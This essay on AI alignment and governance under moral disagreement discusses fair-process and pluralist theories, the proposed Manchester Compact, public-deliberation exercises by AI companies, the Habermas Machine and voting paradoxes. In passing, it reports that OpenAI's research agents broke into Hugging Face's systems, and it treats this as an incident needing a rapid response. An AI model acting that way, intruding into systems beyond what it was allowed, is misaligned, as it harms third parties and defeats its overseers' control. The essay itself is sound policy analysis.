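Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, put more weight on the process, arguing that the right principles for AI are those that fair processes produce, and that these principles can differ between contexts. They reject the idea that an AI system is aligned if it follows its user's intentions, or if it is helpful, honest and harmless, because neither standard gives enough guidance when a system affects several parties or takes seriously the need to justify its behaviour to all of them. For example, if a landlord's AI agent negotiates a lease, following the landlord's intentions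 may mean exploiting a tenant who misunderstands the contract, although the tenant also has a claim to fair treatment.

Current training methods do not clearly meet this standard. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, examines three: collecting moral judgments from the public, training models on people's ratings of answers, and training them on written principles. It concludes that when people reasonably disagree, none of these methods gives good grounds for believing that a controversial answer is correct or for claiming the political authority to impose it.

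A fair process could provide that authority, but people also disagree about which processes are fair. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council and then continued the experiment the council wanted to end. Officials could argue that this was fair because elected politicians should have the final say, and council members could reply that consultation means little if the city can ignore the council's advice.

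### Living together without convergence

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, would stop looking for common values. In *Societal and technological progress*, they argue that much work on AI alignment relies on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that under ideal conditions rational people would eventually agree on a single ethics. They consider this assumption optional and doubtful, because many disagreements persist despite education, information and time to think. Instead of asking how to align AI with human values, they would ask "How can we live together?"

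Leibo and colleagues argue that societies hold together through courts, legislatures, conventions and habits of compromise. People obey a rule they dislike because they accept the body that made it, benefit from the system, fear punishment or are used to the rule. Leibo and colleagues also doubt that developers can escape the problem by using only abstract principles, such as preventing harm, because developers have to interpret those principles and will rely on the assumptions of their own culture to do so.

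They propose four principles for designing AI systems:

- Systems should have enough information about the situation they are in.
- Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- Systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval.
- Users, developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over what is appropriate.

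For example, a mildly offensive joke might be fine from an AI that helps comedy writers but not from one that provides technical support. An AI that has to suit every setting will end up bland.

The proposal is strongest where most of the effects stay within one community, and needs common rules where they don't. Leibo and colleagues want the company that supplies the underlying model to maintain basic safety limits, and someone has to decide what those limits are. They recognise a similar problem with preventing human extinction. Everyone may want to prevent it, but people disagree about which costs are acceptable and who should pay them, and each country may leave the expense to others.

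Like Leibo and colleagues, Gabriel expects moral disagreement to last, but they differ over what makes a settlement stable. Rawls would have called institutions that people obey out of fear or habit a mere modus vivendi, an arrangement that a party may abandon once it is strong enough. A company with far more capable AI than anyone else might be that strong. Leibo and colleagues answer that society should spread power across many institutions so that no party becomes that dominant. This may be more reliable than hoping that a dominant company will keep its principles, but it works only if the institutions act in time.

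*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, which Gabriel co-wrote with Levine, Franklin and others, is closer to his position. It argues that AI systems should approximate the agreements that people with different values would reach, using shortcuts when a full analysis would take too long. A shortcut could be as simple as following a convention that most people already accept.

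### Suppressed conflict and majority decision

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe thinks seeking consensus is dangerous. In "Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?" (1999), she argues that every consensus excludes somebody and rests partly on power, and that calling a consensus reasonable hides this exclusion and makes the excluded look unreasonable. She later gave the example of Austria, where the two main parties governed together for much of the postwar period. This left voters little choice between them, and Jörg Haider's far-right party gained support by presenting itself as the only opposition.

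Mouffe wants politics to turn enemies into adversaries, who fight over policy but accept each other's right to do so. For AI, this would mean arguing openly about who gains and who loses, for example between a company that wants to automate its call centres and the people who work in them. A joint statement on responsible AI could make that conflict harder to see. Leibo and colleagues cite Mouffe in support, although she might find their talk of managing conflict too mild. Her account also depends on some agreement, because adversaries must share a commitment to liberty and equality even though they interpret both differently. This is close to sharing a concept while holding different conceptions of it.

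In *Law and Disagreement*, Waldron argues that people who disagree about justice still need a common rule, and that voting lets them choose one without pretending to agree. He thinks majority decision respects people because it gives each person's view equal weight. The usual objection is that a majority can oppress a minority, so courts should protect basic rights. Waldron replies that people also disagree about what those rights are, and that judges settle their own disagreements by majority vote. His case is strongest in a society where most people take rights seriously and the legislature works well. An equal vote would do little for a Dalit loan applicant if most voters approved of a lending model that disadvantaged her caste.

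Even a fair vote may not produce a clear winner. Suppose three equal groups of voters disagree about a powerful AI system.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious voters | Ban it | License it | Leave it unrestricted |
| Moderate voters | License it | Leave it unrestricted | Ban it |
| Voters who distrust big companies | Leave it unrestricted | Ban it | License it |

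The last group thinks a licence would give a few companies control, so it believes either everyone or no one should have the system. Two-thirds of voters prefer a ban to a licence, two-thirds prefer a licence to no restriction, and two-thirds prefer no restriction to a ban. Whichever option they choose, a majority would rather have another. If they vote on two options at a time, whoever sets the order can decide the result.

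Majority voting also requires an agreed electorate. No world parliament can vote on rules for AI, so governments have to negotiate them.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The compact has four guardrails, which leave much undefined.

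| Guardrail | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Whose wishes count, and whether people must approve an action or only be able to stop it |
| Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents | What counts as an incident, and how quick is quick enough |
| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Who appoints and pays the experts, and what happens if they find a problem |
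| The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Who counts as a bad actor, and who decides |

Human control of AI is a promising subject for an overlapping consensus. A democrat may support it because voters should govern themselves, a religious believer because machines lack moral responsibility, and an authoritarian government because it wants to stay in charge. The details still matter, because Burnham wants elected governments to shape AI's future, but a government that used AI to silence its opponents could also claim that humans were fully in control.

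The principle could require a lot or very little. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warned in a letter to Burnham that there is no known way to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). A strict reading of the first guardrail would therefore rule out models already in use. Faisal also reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. OpenAI would have to change how it works if control means that a person must direct each step of AI development, but it might have to change very little if a person only has to be able to halt the process.

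Burnham's proposal is so far an invitation, and the announcement names no other government or company that has accepted it. Earlier signs from Washington were discouraging. In September, President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", a position that *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's. Trump also rejected both the global AI rules Burnham was seeking through the G20 (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*) and calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

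Companies have been more willing to sign general statements. On 4 December, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments to a "human-centred approach" to AI. The negotiations began two months earlier, after a meeting with King Charles III, so the principles were not a response to Burnham. Developers had already moved closer together on independent checks, which the third guardrail would require. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported independent testing in July but disagreed about the American government's role.

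The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham will host the Manchester summit in November 2027 (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). Britain is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A government that wants weak rules could therefore also delay British legislation by prolonging the talks.

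Negotiators could make faster progress by starting with specific cases, as Sunstein's judges do. Britain's planned cyber security law would require essential services such as hospitals and water companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Governments that cannot agree on what human control means might still agree to require AI developers to report within 24 hours when their agents break into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

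## What public deliberation about AI has produced

Since 2022, AI companies and governments have asked many thousands of people what AI should do. Some of these exercises were mini-publics, in which citizens chosen by lottery to be representative learn about a question, discuss it and recommend an answer. Others were closer to opinion surveys. Whoever commissioned them was generally free to ignore the results.

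### How a mini-public works

The organisers first invite people at random, often from 10,000 households or more. Most never reply, and those who do tend to be older, better educated and more interested in politics than the rest. The organisers correct for this with a second lottery. Suppose 400 people accept, 280 of them graduates, in a country where 40% of adults have a degree. To fill 100 places, the organisers draw 40 of the 280 graduates and 60 of the 120 others. They balance the group by age, sex and region in the same way, but can't balance it for things they haven't measured, such as trust in government. Many organisers pay members and cover childcare so that people with little money or time can come.

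The members then spend several days learning about the issue. They question people the decision would affect and experts who disagree with one another. An advisory group that includes supporters of each side usually checks the briefing material. Between hearings, the members talk in small groups, with a facilitator who keeps the most confident members from dominating. At the end they draft recommendations and vote on them, and a recommendation often needs a large majority, such as 80%, to pass.

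What happens to the recommendations depends on whoever commissioned the work. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended allowing abortion. Parliament called a referendum on repealing the constitutional ban, and 66% of voters supported repeal in 2018. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of 150 citizens "without filter", but his government then rejected or weakened many of them. Amsterdam continued the welfare experiment that its council of benefit recipients, which was not chosen by lottery, had advised against.

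### Why discussion might change people's minds

Most people have little reason to spend days studying a policy question, since one vote or survey answer will rarely change anything. Polls therefore often record opinions that people have not thought much about. For example, only a third of respondents in the Dutch and Australian survey on breast screening could identify the correct definition of overdiagnosis. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that polls give only broad indications of how the public might judge rival proposals for regulating AI. Members of a mini-public have time to learn, and they may have to defend an opinion to someone who would bear its consequences.

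James Fishkin of Stanford University developed Deliberative Polling to measure how deliberation changes people's opinions. Participants answer the same questions before and after they deliberate. In 2019 his team brought 523 American voters to Texas for a long weekend. Support among Republicans for sending all undocumented immigrants home fell from 79% to 40%, and support among Democrats for a $15 minimum wage fell from 83% to 59%.

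Such changes could come from the briefing material rather than the discussion. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers* describes a recent poll of more than 700 Californians on the future of their state. The poll used two control groups, only one of which saw the video briefing, so comparing them shows how much the video alone changed people's answers.

Discussion can also make people more extreme. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie arranged separate discussions among residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Afterwards the Boulder groups were more liberal on climate policy, affirmative action and same-sex unions, and the Colorado Springs groups were more conservative. The groups included no political opponents and received no balanced briefing, which suggests that the benefits of deliberation depend heavily on choosing participants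 by lottery and on the learning stage.

### What AI companies have asked the public

Few of the best-known exercises run for AI companies had all the features of a mini-public.

| Organisers | Participants | Task | Did participants talk to one another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta and Stanford, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 in 32 countries | Discuss rules on bullying in virtual reality | Yes, in small online groups |
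| Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI, 2023 | 1,000 Americans | Rank statements about making AI safe | No, except six who met OpenAI |
| Anthropic and Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them | No |
| Meta and Stanford, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 each time, in several countries | Discuss rules for AI chatbots | Yes, in small online groups |
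| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 in 19 countries | Rank a chatbot's possible answers | No |

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) is a non-profit that develops ways to involve the public in decisions about technology. In its 2023 project with Anthropic, participants wrote short principles and voted on other people's, using software that groups people by how they vote. Anthropic and CIP kept the principles that both main groups supported and trained a research model on the resulting "public constitution". This constitution overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic had written itself. The political theorist Hélène Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the research model's outputs were less biased in some areas than the standard model's.

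The selection rule excluded a principle that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and another that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare, because the groups disagreed about them. The public constitution therefore gave the model least guidance where the public was most divided. The exercise also had little practical effect. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic used one clause from it, on respect for people with disabilities, to train a model that it released. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. Landemore points out that a small team wrote it with some outside experts but without a public process.

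The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a project with OpenAI. Participants saw two statements at a time and chose the one that mattered more for making AI safe. They strongly favoured regulation, and cared more about good oversight in general than about any particular danger. The five most popular of the 136 statements all came from participants, though the organisers had written two-thirds of the list, which is a good reason to let people add their own ideas. But the organisers removed statements they considered impossible to act on, such as one saying that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL", so participants could not vote to do without AI.

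OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public opinion with the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and gave reasons. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure is based on pairs of answers, random rankings would agree about 50% of the time. The disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

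OpenAI's researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which the company then reviewed internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants also wanted models to write erotica for consenting adults and political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI rejected tailored political content because it risked large-scale targeted manipulation, and put off a decision on erotica until it had done more research.

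The refusal on political content is easy to defend, because a person who judges one answer at a time has little reason to consider how a million such answers would affect an election. Participants might have raised this in a discussion. OpenAI acknowledges that participants did not weigh principles against each other, and that it never asked them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

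Meta's forums came closer to a mini-public: participants received briefing material, questioned experts and talked in small groups by video. In the 2023 forum, participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States mostly accepted that a chatbot could use past conversations to improve its answers, as long as users knew. It is hard to trace what Meta changed as a result. Stanford has since extended the format to several companies at once. In late 2025, about 500 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. They were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones, unless the user approved each action.

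CIP now runs its own Global Dialogues, in which roughly 1,000 people from dozens of countries answer open questions and vote on one another's answers. It repeats them several times a year to track changes in opinion. Participants have repeatedly reported trusting their chatbot more than the company that made it. Because they exchange written answers, participants interact more than poll respondents do but much less than members of an assembly.

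### Questions about risk

None of the company exercises asked participants how much risk they would accept. Two British citizens' juries came closest in 2019, and Sabine van der Veer and colleagues described them in 2021. The 36 jurors met for five days in Coventry or Manchester and compared three imaginary AI systems. One was 75% accurate and could fully explain its decisions, one was 85% accurate and could partly explain them, and one was 95% accurate and could not explain them.

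Most jurors preferred the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors with patients, but they gave explanations more weight in hiring and criminal justice. Among 1,000 stroke patients, the most accurate system would make 50 mistakes, and the system that best explained its decisions would make 250. The jurors who chose the more accurate system weighed accuracy against explanations and judged 200 additional mistakes an unacceptable risk. Britain's data protection regulator, which had helped to commission the juries, drew on the results in its guidance on explaining AI decisions.

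In May 2026 California opened a public deliberation on AI to all its residents, the first time its Engaged California programme had covered the whole state. *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (California Governor's Office, 2026) describes two phases: an open call for views on AI, work and the economy, then live discussions in a smaller group resembling the state's workforce. If the state chose that group only from people who had signed up, it could balance the group by occupation or age but would still miss people who had never heard of the programme or didn't trust the state enough to join.

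More than 2,700 people took part in Engaged California's programme on AI, according to its *What we heard*. Three ideas had the strongest support: making AI companies answer for the harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely (*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026)). The third idea is to limit AI use, but it does not specify the limits. An executive order quoted in the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI* requires agencies to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable", which gives them wide discretion. AB 2103, a bill on the programme, proposed annual reports that would cover what had happened to the previous year's recommendations, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.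 These reports would make it easier to see when an agency had dropped a recommendation without announcing it.

### The Habermas Machine

Good discussion needs small groups, so mini-publics are expensive and leave almost everyone out. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a possible remedy in *Science*, the Habermas Machine. They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that fair and open discussion can lead people to agreement.

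The system works with small groups, typically of five people, who never talk to one another:

- Each person writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
- A language model drafts many possible group statements.
- A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
- The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes, and shows the group the winner.
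- Each person criticises it, and the system repeats the process with the criticisms added.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated the machine's as clearer and fairer. Agreement within groups was about eight percentage points higher after the process. The revised statements also gave weight to criticisms from people with minority views instead of simply repeating the majority's view. Results were similar in a group of 200 people selected to resemble the British population.

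The human mediators were ordinary participants who could earn a bonus for writing a good statement, so the 56% is weak evidence about whether the machine would do better than a trained facilitator. The system also did not check facts, so a group that began with a false belief could end up with a well-written statement of it.

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology scholar Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that agreeing on a text is not the same as deliberating. People deliberate partly to understand one another, and arguing with an opponent can reveal what that person cares about. Tessler and colleagues did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another more. Sætra also worries that people who think a machine is neutral will examine its statements less critically.

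The objection is convincing if the machine replaces a conversation, but weaker if it helps people write down conclusions they have already reached by talking. For very large groups, the realistic alternative is often a survey, in which participants have no contact with each other either. A group may still endorse a statement because it is vague. Organisers could check for this by asking members to apply the statement to a specific case.

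Other tools summarise thousands of comments at once, which makes it easier to lose minority views. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, 200 of which warn about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary that is accurate overall might group those 200 under "community impact" or leave them out. Weinberg recommends showing people how the software classified their comments so that they can correct any errors.

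### Why opinions do not simply add up

Even a group that reasons well may not have a single opinion. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla must decide whether a hospital should deploy an AI system. All three think it should only if the risk is low enough and the benefit high enough.

| | Is the risk low enough? | Is the benefit high enough? | Should the hospital deploy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
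| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but the majority contradicts itself by holding that the system passes both tests and that the hospital should reject it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no method can accept every consistent set of opinions, give each person the same influence, treat each question in the same way and always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments.

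If the group votes on the two reasons and lets the conclusion follow, the hospital deploys the system even though two of the three members oppose it. If the group votes only on the conclusion, it rejects the system without a reason that most members share. Whoever chooses what goes on the ballot therefore decides the outcome. Voting on the reasons also tempts people to misstate their views, since Ben can get the rejection he wants by pretending to think the risk is too high.

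The same thing can happen with numbers. Suppose Ana estimates the yearly chance of a serious accident at 1 in 10,000 and would accept up to 8 in 10,000. Ben estimates it at 2 in 10,000 and would accept up to 1, while Carla estimates it at 5 and would accept up to 4. Ben and Carla both reject the system, so the majority is against it. But the middle estimate is 2 and the middle limit is 4, so an official who compared those two figures would approve it.

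Deliberation helps with this version of the problem. If the three hear the evidence and all settle on an estimate of 2, Ana and Carla accept the system, Ben rejects it, and the majority agrees with the middle limit. This always happens when an odd number of people share one estimate, because most of their limits are on the same side of it as the middle one. Discussion may also reduce voting cycles, like the one between banning an AI system, licensing it and leaving it unrestricted. List, Fishkin and two colleagues found in 2013 that participants in Deliberative Polls were more likely afterwards to rank options along a common scale, such as from strict to lenient. Cycles can't occur if everybody ranks the options this way.

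### Setting a limit without judging the engineering

A common objection to mini-publics is that experts know more. Experts do know more about how likely a model is to fail, but how much failure people should put up with is a question of value. One reply is therefore to have an assembly decide how much risk is acceptable and for what benefits, and have experts estimate whether a particular system stays within that limit.

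This suits assemblies, whose members can take months over a question of values. An incident like the attack on Hugging Face needs a diagnosis within hours from specialists who can see confidential details, but an assembly could decide in advance what officials may do in such an emergency and later review whether they kept to it. The limit would also apply to later models, so there would be no need to call a new assembly for every release.

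The division isn't entirely clean, because experts' estimates of AI risk vary so much. Suppose an assembly limits the yearly risk of death to 1 in 10,000. The experts' best estimate is 1 in 20,000, but they can't rule out 1 in 1,000. The system passes if only the best estimate counts, and fails if the whole plausible range must be below the limit. How much uncertainty to tolerate is a value judgment, so the assembly should decide that too. It also needs enough technical knowledge to understand what it is accepting. For example, if everyone in a country of 70 million people faced a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, about 7,000 would die each year.

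In the Swedish screening trial, researchers set the margin for additional late diagnoses at 20%. That decision was suited to public deliberation, and an assembly of women of screening age could have made it after hearing from radiologists and patients.

### How much power the public gets

Ovadya and colleagues propose six "democracy levels", modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, to describe how far an organisation has handed over a decision. The table shows how they apply to a company that needs rules on how far its AI may try to persuade people.

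| Level | Who decides the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company alone |
| 1 | The company, after hearing the public's recommendations |
| 2 | The public writes rules that apply unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | The public writes rules that the company must follow if they are feasible |
| 4 | As at level 3, and the process starts automatically, for example before each new model |
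| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place |

The exercises run for Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 1. At level 2, OpenAI could still have refused tailored political content, but only by following a procedure it had announced beforehand. A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding a company to participants' decision can do harm if the participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative. The thousand people who ranked answers individually for OpenAI were probably not ready for level 3.

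Claudia Chwalisz, head of DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, makes a more basic criticism in the organisation's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*. She says the companies choose the questions and often leave out the important ones. Their samples are narrow, and some exclude people who know little about AI. She asks whether an organisation can commission genuine oversight of itself, or whether such exercises are "sophisticated forms of legitimacy-seeking".

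A company that runs its own public deliberation can keep questions it would rather avoid off the agenda. Defenders can answer that companies had to begin somewhere, have learned how to run the process and have published much of their data, but more practice will not solve this problem. In the German-speaking region of Belgium, a permanent council of 24 citizens chosen by lot has selected the topics for separate citizens' assemblies since 2019, and the regional parliament must give reasons when it rejects a recommendation. An AI regulator could set up a similar system and make the companies pay for it.

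### Small samples and existing institutions

A randomly chosen assembly can misrepresent the population by chance. Suppose 55% of the population would accept an AI system after careful thought. An assembly of 101 people has about a 16% chance of producing a majority against it. If three such assemblies meet separately, the chance that at least two produce a majority against it is under 7%. An assembly of 101 also has a 13% chance of including nobody from a minority that makes up 2% of the population, so the organisers may have to reserve places. Larger samples reduce both problems, but they don't correct the bias that arises if people who decline invitations differ from those who accept.

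Existing democratic institutions might make public deliberation about AI unnecessary. In "Against 'Democratizing AI'" (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that wider participation would partly duplicate the work of legislatures, courts and agencies, which already govern much of what AI is used for. Participation also takes time and money, which disadvantaged people have least of, and participants may overlook moral problems that do not affect them. Himmelreich would rather make government agencies more democratic than hold more public consultations.

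The objection that assemblies take too much time is strong. If a country held a five-day assembly of 100 people for each of 1,000 public AI systems, it would use half a million days of people's time. Assemblies therefore make most sense for a few general questions, such as a limit on risk that applies to many systems. The objection that they duplicate the work of existing institutions is weaker for frontier AI, because companies still make most decisions about acceptable risk themselves. An assembly can also work for an existing institution instead of competing with it. The European Union already does this with its citizens' panels, one of which has made recommendations on democratic resilience (European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*).

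*A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) defends participation even where it does not improve the outcome. Wielinga and Buijsman argue that developers treat people as equals only if they listen to those whose lives a system will affect and show that they take those people's needs seriously. They cite a 2019 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make it seem fairer. Letting the groups discuss and change the result did, although 80% of the groups left it as it was. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that the groups may have discovered that no other division was better. If so, the groups still valued the chance to check the outcome, which is a reason to give people that chance.

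Being heard matters less to people if nothing they say can change the decision. The groups in Lee's experiment could overrule the algorithm, a power that participants in OpenAI's survey did not have over the company.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore has argued for several years that randomly chosen citizens should help to govern AI, including in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023). In August 2026, Landemore proposed a three-stage plan. Chatbots would first ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from AI and what it should never do. Smaller groups would then discuss the results online, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies would send their conclusions to a global assembly, which could amend or replace the earlier text.

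The first stage is technically plausible, since Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week in 2025. But chatbot users are not a representative sample of humanity, and the models that summarised their answers might distort them. Landemore cites *The Economist*, which compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found some models more secular or individualist than any of those societies. She replies that many respected constitutions were also written by an unrepresentative few and corrected by later generations. Those corrections often took more than a century, however, and she proposes the quick first stage because there may be little time.

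In September, after the heads of leading companies had called for a slower pace, she and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, wrote about how fast AI should advance. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) compare the companies and governments to the hunters in a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Together the hunters can catch a stag, which would feed them all for days. Each could catch a hare alone, but if one leaves to do so, the stag escapes. No hunter prefers the hare, and each would settle for it only after he stopped trusting the others.

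Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each party, racing is worth 4 whatever the others do, and slowing down while someone else races is worth nothing. A party should then slow down if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that all the others will. With five others, each 80% likely to keep its word, the chance is only 33%, so it races. If better information raises each party's likelihood to 95%, the chance is 77%, and it slows down without being forced to. Landemore and Tang conclude that the parties need a way to verify what the others are doing and a witness they all believe. Evaluators who are engaged by a company and apply its own risk thresholds would not reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

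The argument depends on how much winning the race is worth. If a party that raced while the others waited would gain 12 instead of 4, it would do better to race whatever it expected them to do, and reassurance would not help. Landemore and Tang think a temporary lead is worth less than that because it could ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that considers the danger small, or its rival's victory intolerable, will disagree. President Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, which suggests that his government does not see the situation as a stag hunt.

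Supporters of global assemblies have begun to prepare for one. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes plans for a permanent assembly that would start with climate change. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to make citizen deliberation part of international negotiations. In September 2026, it was designing a toolkit to help communities hold their own assemblies.

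The organisers of a global assembly would have to decide how to share out the seats. If they allotted 1,000 seats by population, India would have about 180, China 170 and the United States 40. The US government would be unlikely to let such a body decide how fast American companies move, and members from authoritarian countries might not feel free to speak. The organisers could require a majority in every region as well as overall. Rival governments might then find the result more credible, but any one region could block a proposal.

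## Which decisions can be left to local choice

Many decisions about AI do not need the single answer that a global assembly would give. People who disagree about values can sometimes live with the disagreement by letting each place decide for itself. A city that dislikes automated welfare checks can do without them while its neighbour uses them.

### The case for deciding locally

Subsidiarity is the principle that a decision belongs at the lowest level of government able to make it well. Under the Treaty on European Union, where the Union shares a power with its member states, it may act only if they cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves and the Union can do so better because of the action's scale or effects. National parliaments have two votes each, and objections worth a third of the votes normally oblige the European Commission to reconsider a proposal. In practice, the principle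 makes EU legislators justify their proposals more often than it stops them. By 2024 parliaments had reached the threshold three times, and the Commission had withdrawn one of the three proposals.

The American economist Wallace Oates made the argument precise in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). His decentralization theorem applies to a public service that affects only local residents and costs the same whoever provides it. For such a service, local governments that give their residents what they want do at least as well as a central government that provides the same level everywhere, and they do better if tastes differ between places.

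Suppose two cities of equal size must decide how many hours a caseworker spends checking each welfare application that an algorithm flags. Residents of one want 2 hours and residents of the other want 6. A national rule of 4 hours leaves both cities 2 hours from what they want. If the loss of well-being equals the square of that gap, each city loses 4 units under the national rule and nothing if it decides for itself. In general, if the preferred levels differ by *d*, each city loses *d*²/4 under the best single rule.

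The theorem assumes that a central government must treat everyone alike. The government could in principle require 2 hours in one city and 6 in the other, but local officials usually know more about what residents want, and national politicians find unequal rules hard to defend.

Local choice also lets places learn from one another. In 1932 the American judge Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try experiments without risk to the rest of the country. But the economist Susan Rose-Ackerman argued in 1980 that local politicians have too little reason to experiment. They may lose the next election if an experiment fails, while other places can copy a successful one without taking that risk.

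### Where local choice goes wrong

Oates's result changes when harm crosses borders. Suppose the two cities share records, so that a mistake in one can follow a family to the other, and each extra hour of checking in one city is worth *s* units to its neighbour. Each city still chooses the 2 or 6 hours that suit its own residents. The best levels for both cities together would be higher by *s*/2, and falling short costs *s*²/4 per city. The best single rule still costs *d*²/4 per city, so local choice is better only if

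*d > s*,

which means that tastes must differ by more than the effect on the neighbour. Here *d* is 4. If *s* is 1, local choice costs each city 0.25 units and a single rule costs 4. If *s* is 6, local choice costs 9 and the single rule still costs 4.

Competition between regions can lower standards even when all of them would prefer high ones. A region that wants a company's jobs may offer weaker rules than its neighbours, who then weaken theirs. Strict rules in one place can also raise standards elsewhere, which the political scientist David Vogel called the California effect in 1995. Carmakers that had to meet California's strict emission rules had less reason to oppose similar rules in other places. The outcome depends largely on whether a company can avoid a rule by moving. It can train a model elsewhere to avoid a local rule on training, but avoiding a rule on products sold to Californians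 would mean giving up those customers.

Local majorities may oppress minorities. James Madison argued in 1787 that this is easier in a small society, where fewer people have to combine to form a majority. Unhappy residents can move, but poor people often can't afford to. National majorities oppress people too, so Madison's point supports guaranteeing basic rights everywhere and doesn't require the national government to decide everything else.

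Different rules in each place also raise companies' costs. If each set of rules costs a company $200,000 to follow, 50 sets cost $10 million. A company with $10 billion in revenue could easily pay that, but a start-up with $5 million could not. Rules that differ only in strictness cost less, because a company can follow the strictest one everywhere. It can't do that if one state requires lenders to record applicants' race and another forbids it.

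### A test applied to four decisions

These limits suggest four questions to ask before leaving a decision to a particular place:

- Do most of the effects fall on people who have a say in the decision?
- Can the place keep a strict rule without driving the activity elsewhere?
- Do outvoted people keep their basic rights whatever the place decides?
- Is a better fit with local values worth the cost of another rulebook?

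| Decision | Effects stay local? | Strict rule sustainable? | Minorities protected? | Variety worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a frontier model | No | Only in a large market | No, most people exposed have no vote | No |
| Police use of face recognition | Mostly | Yes | Only with national safeguards | Yes |
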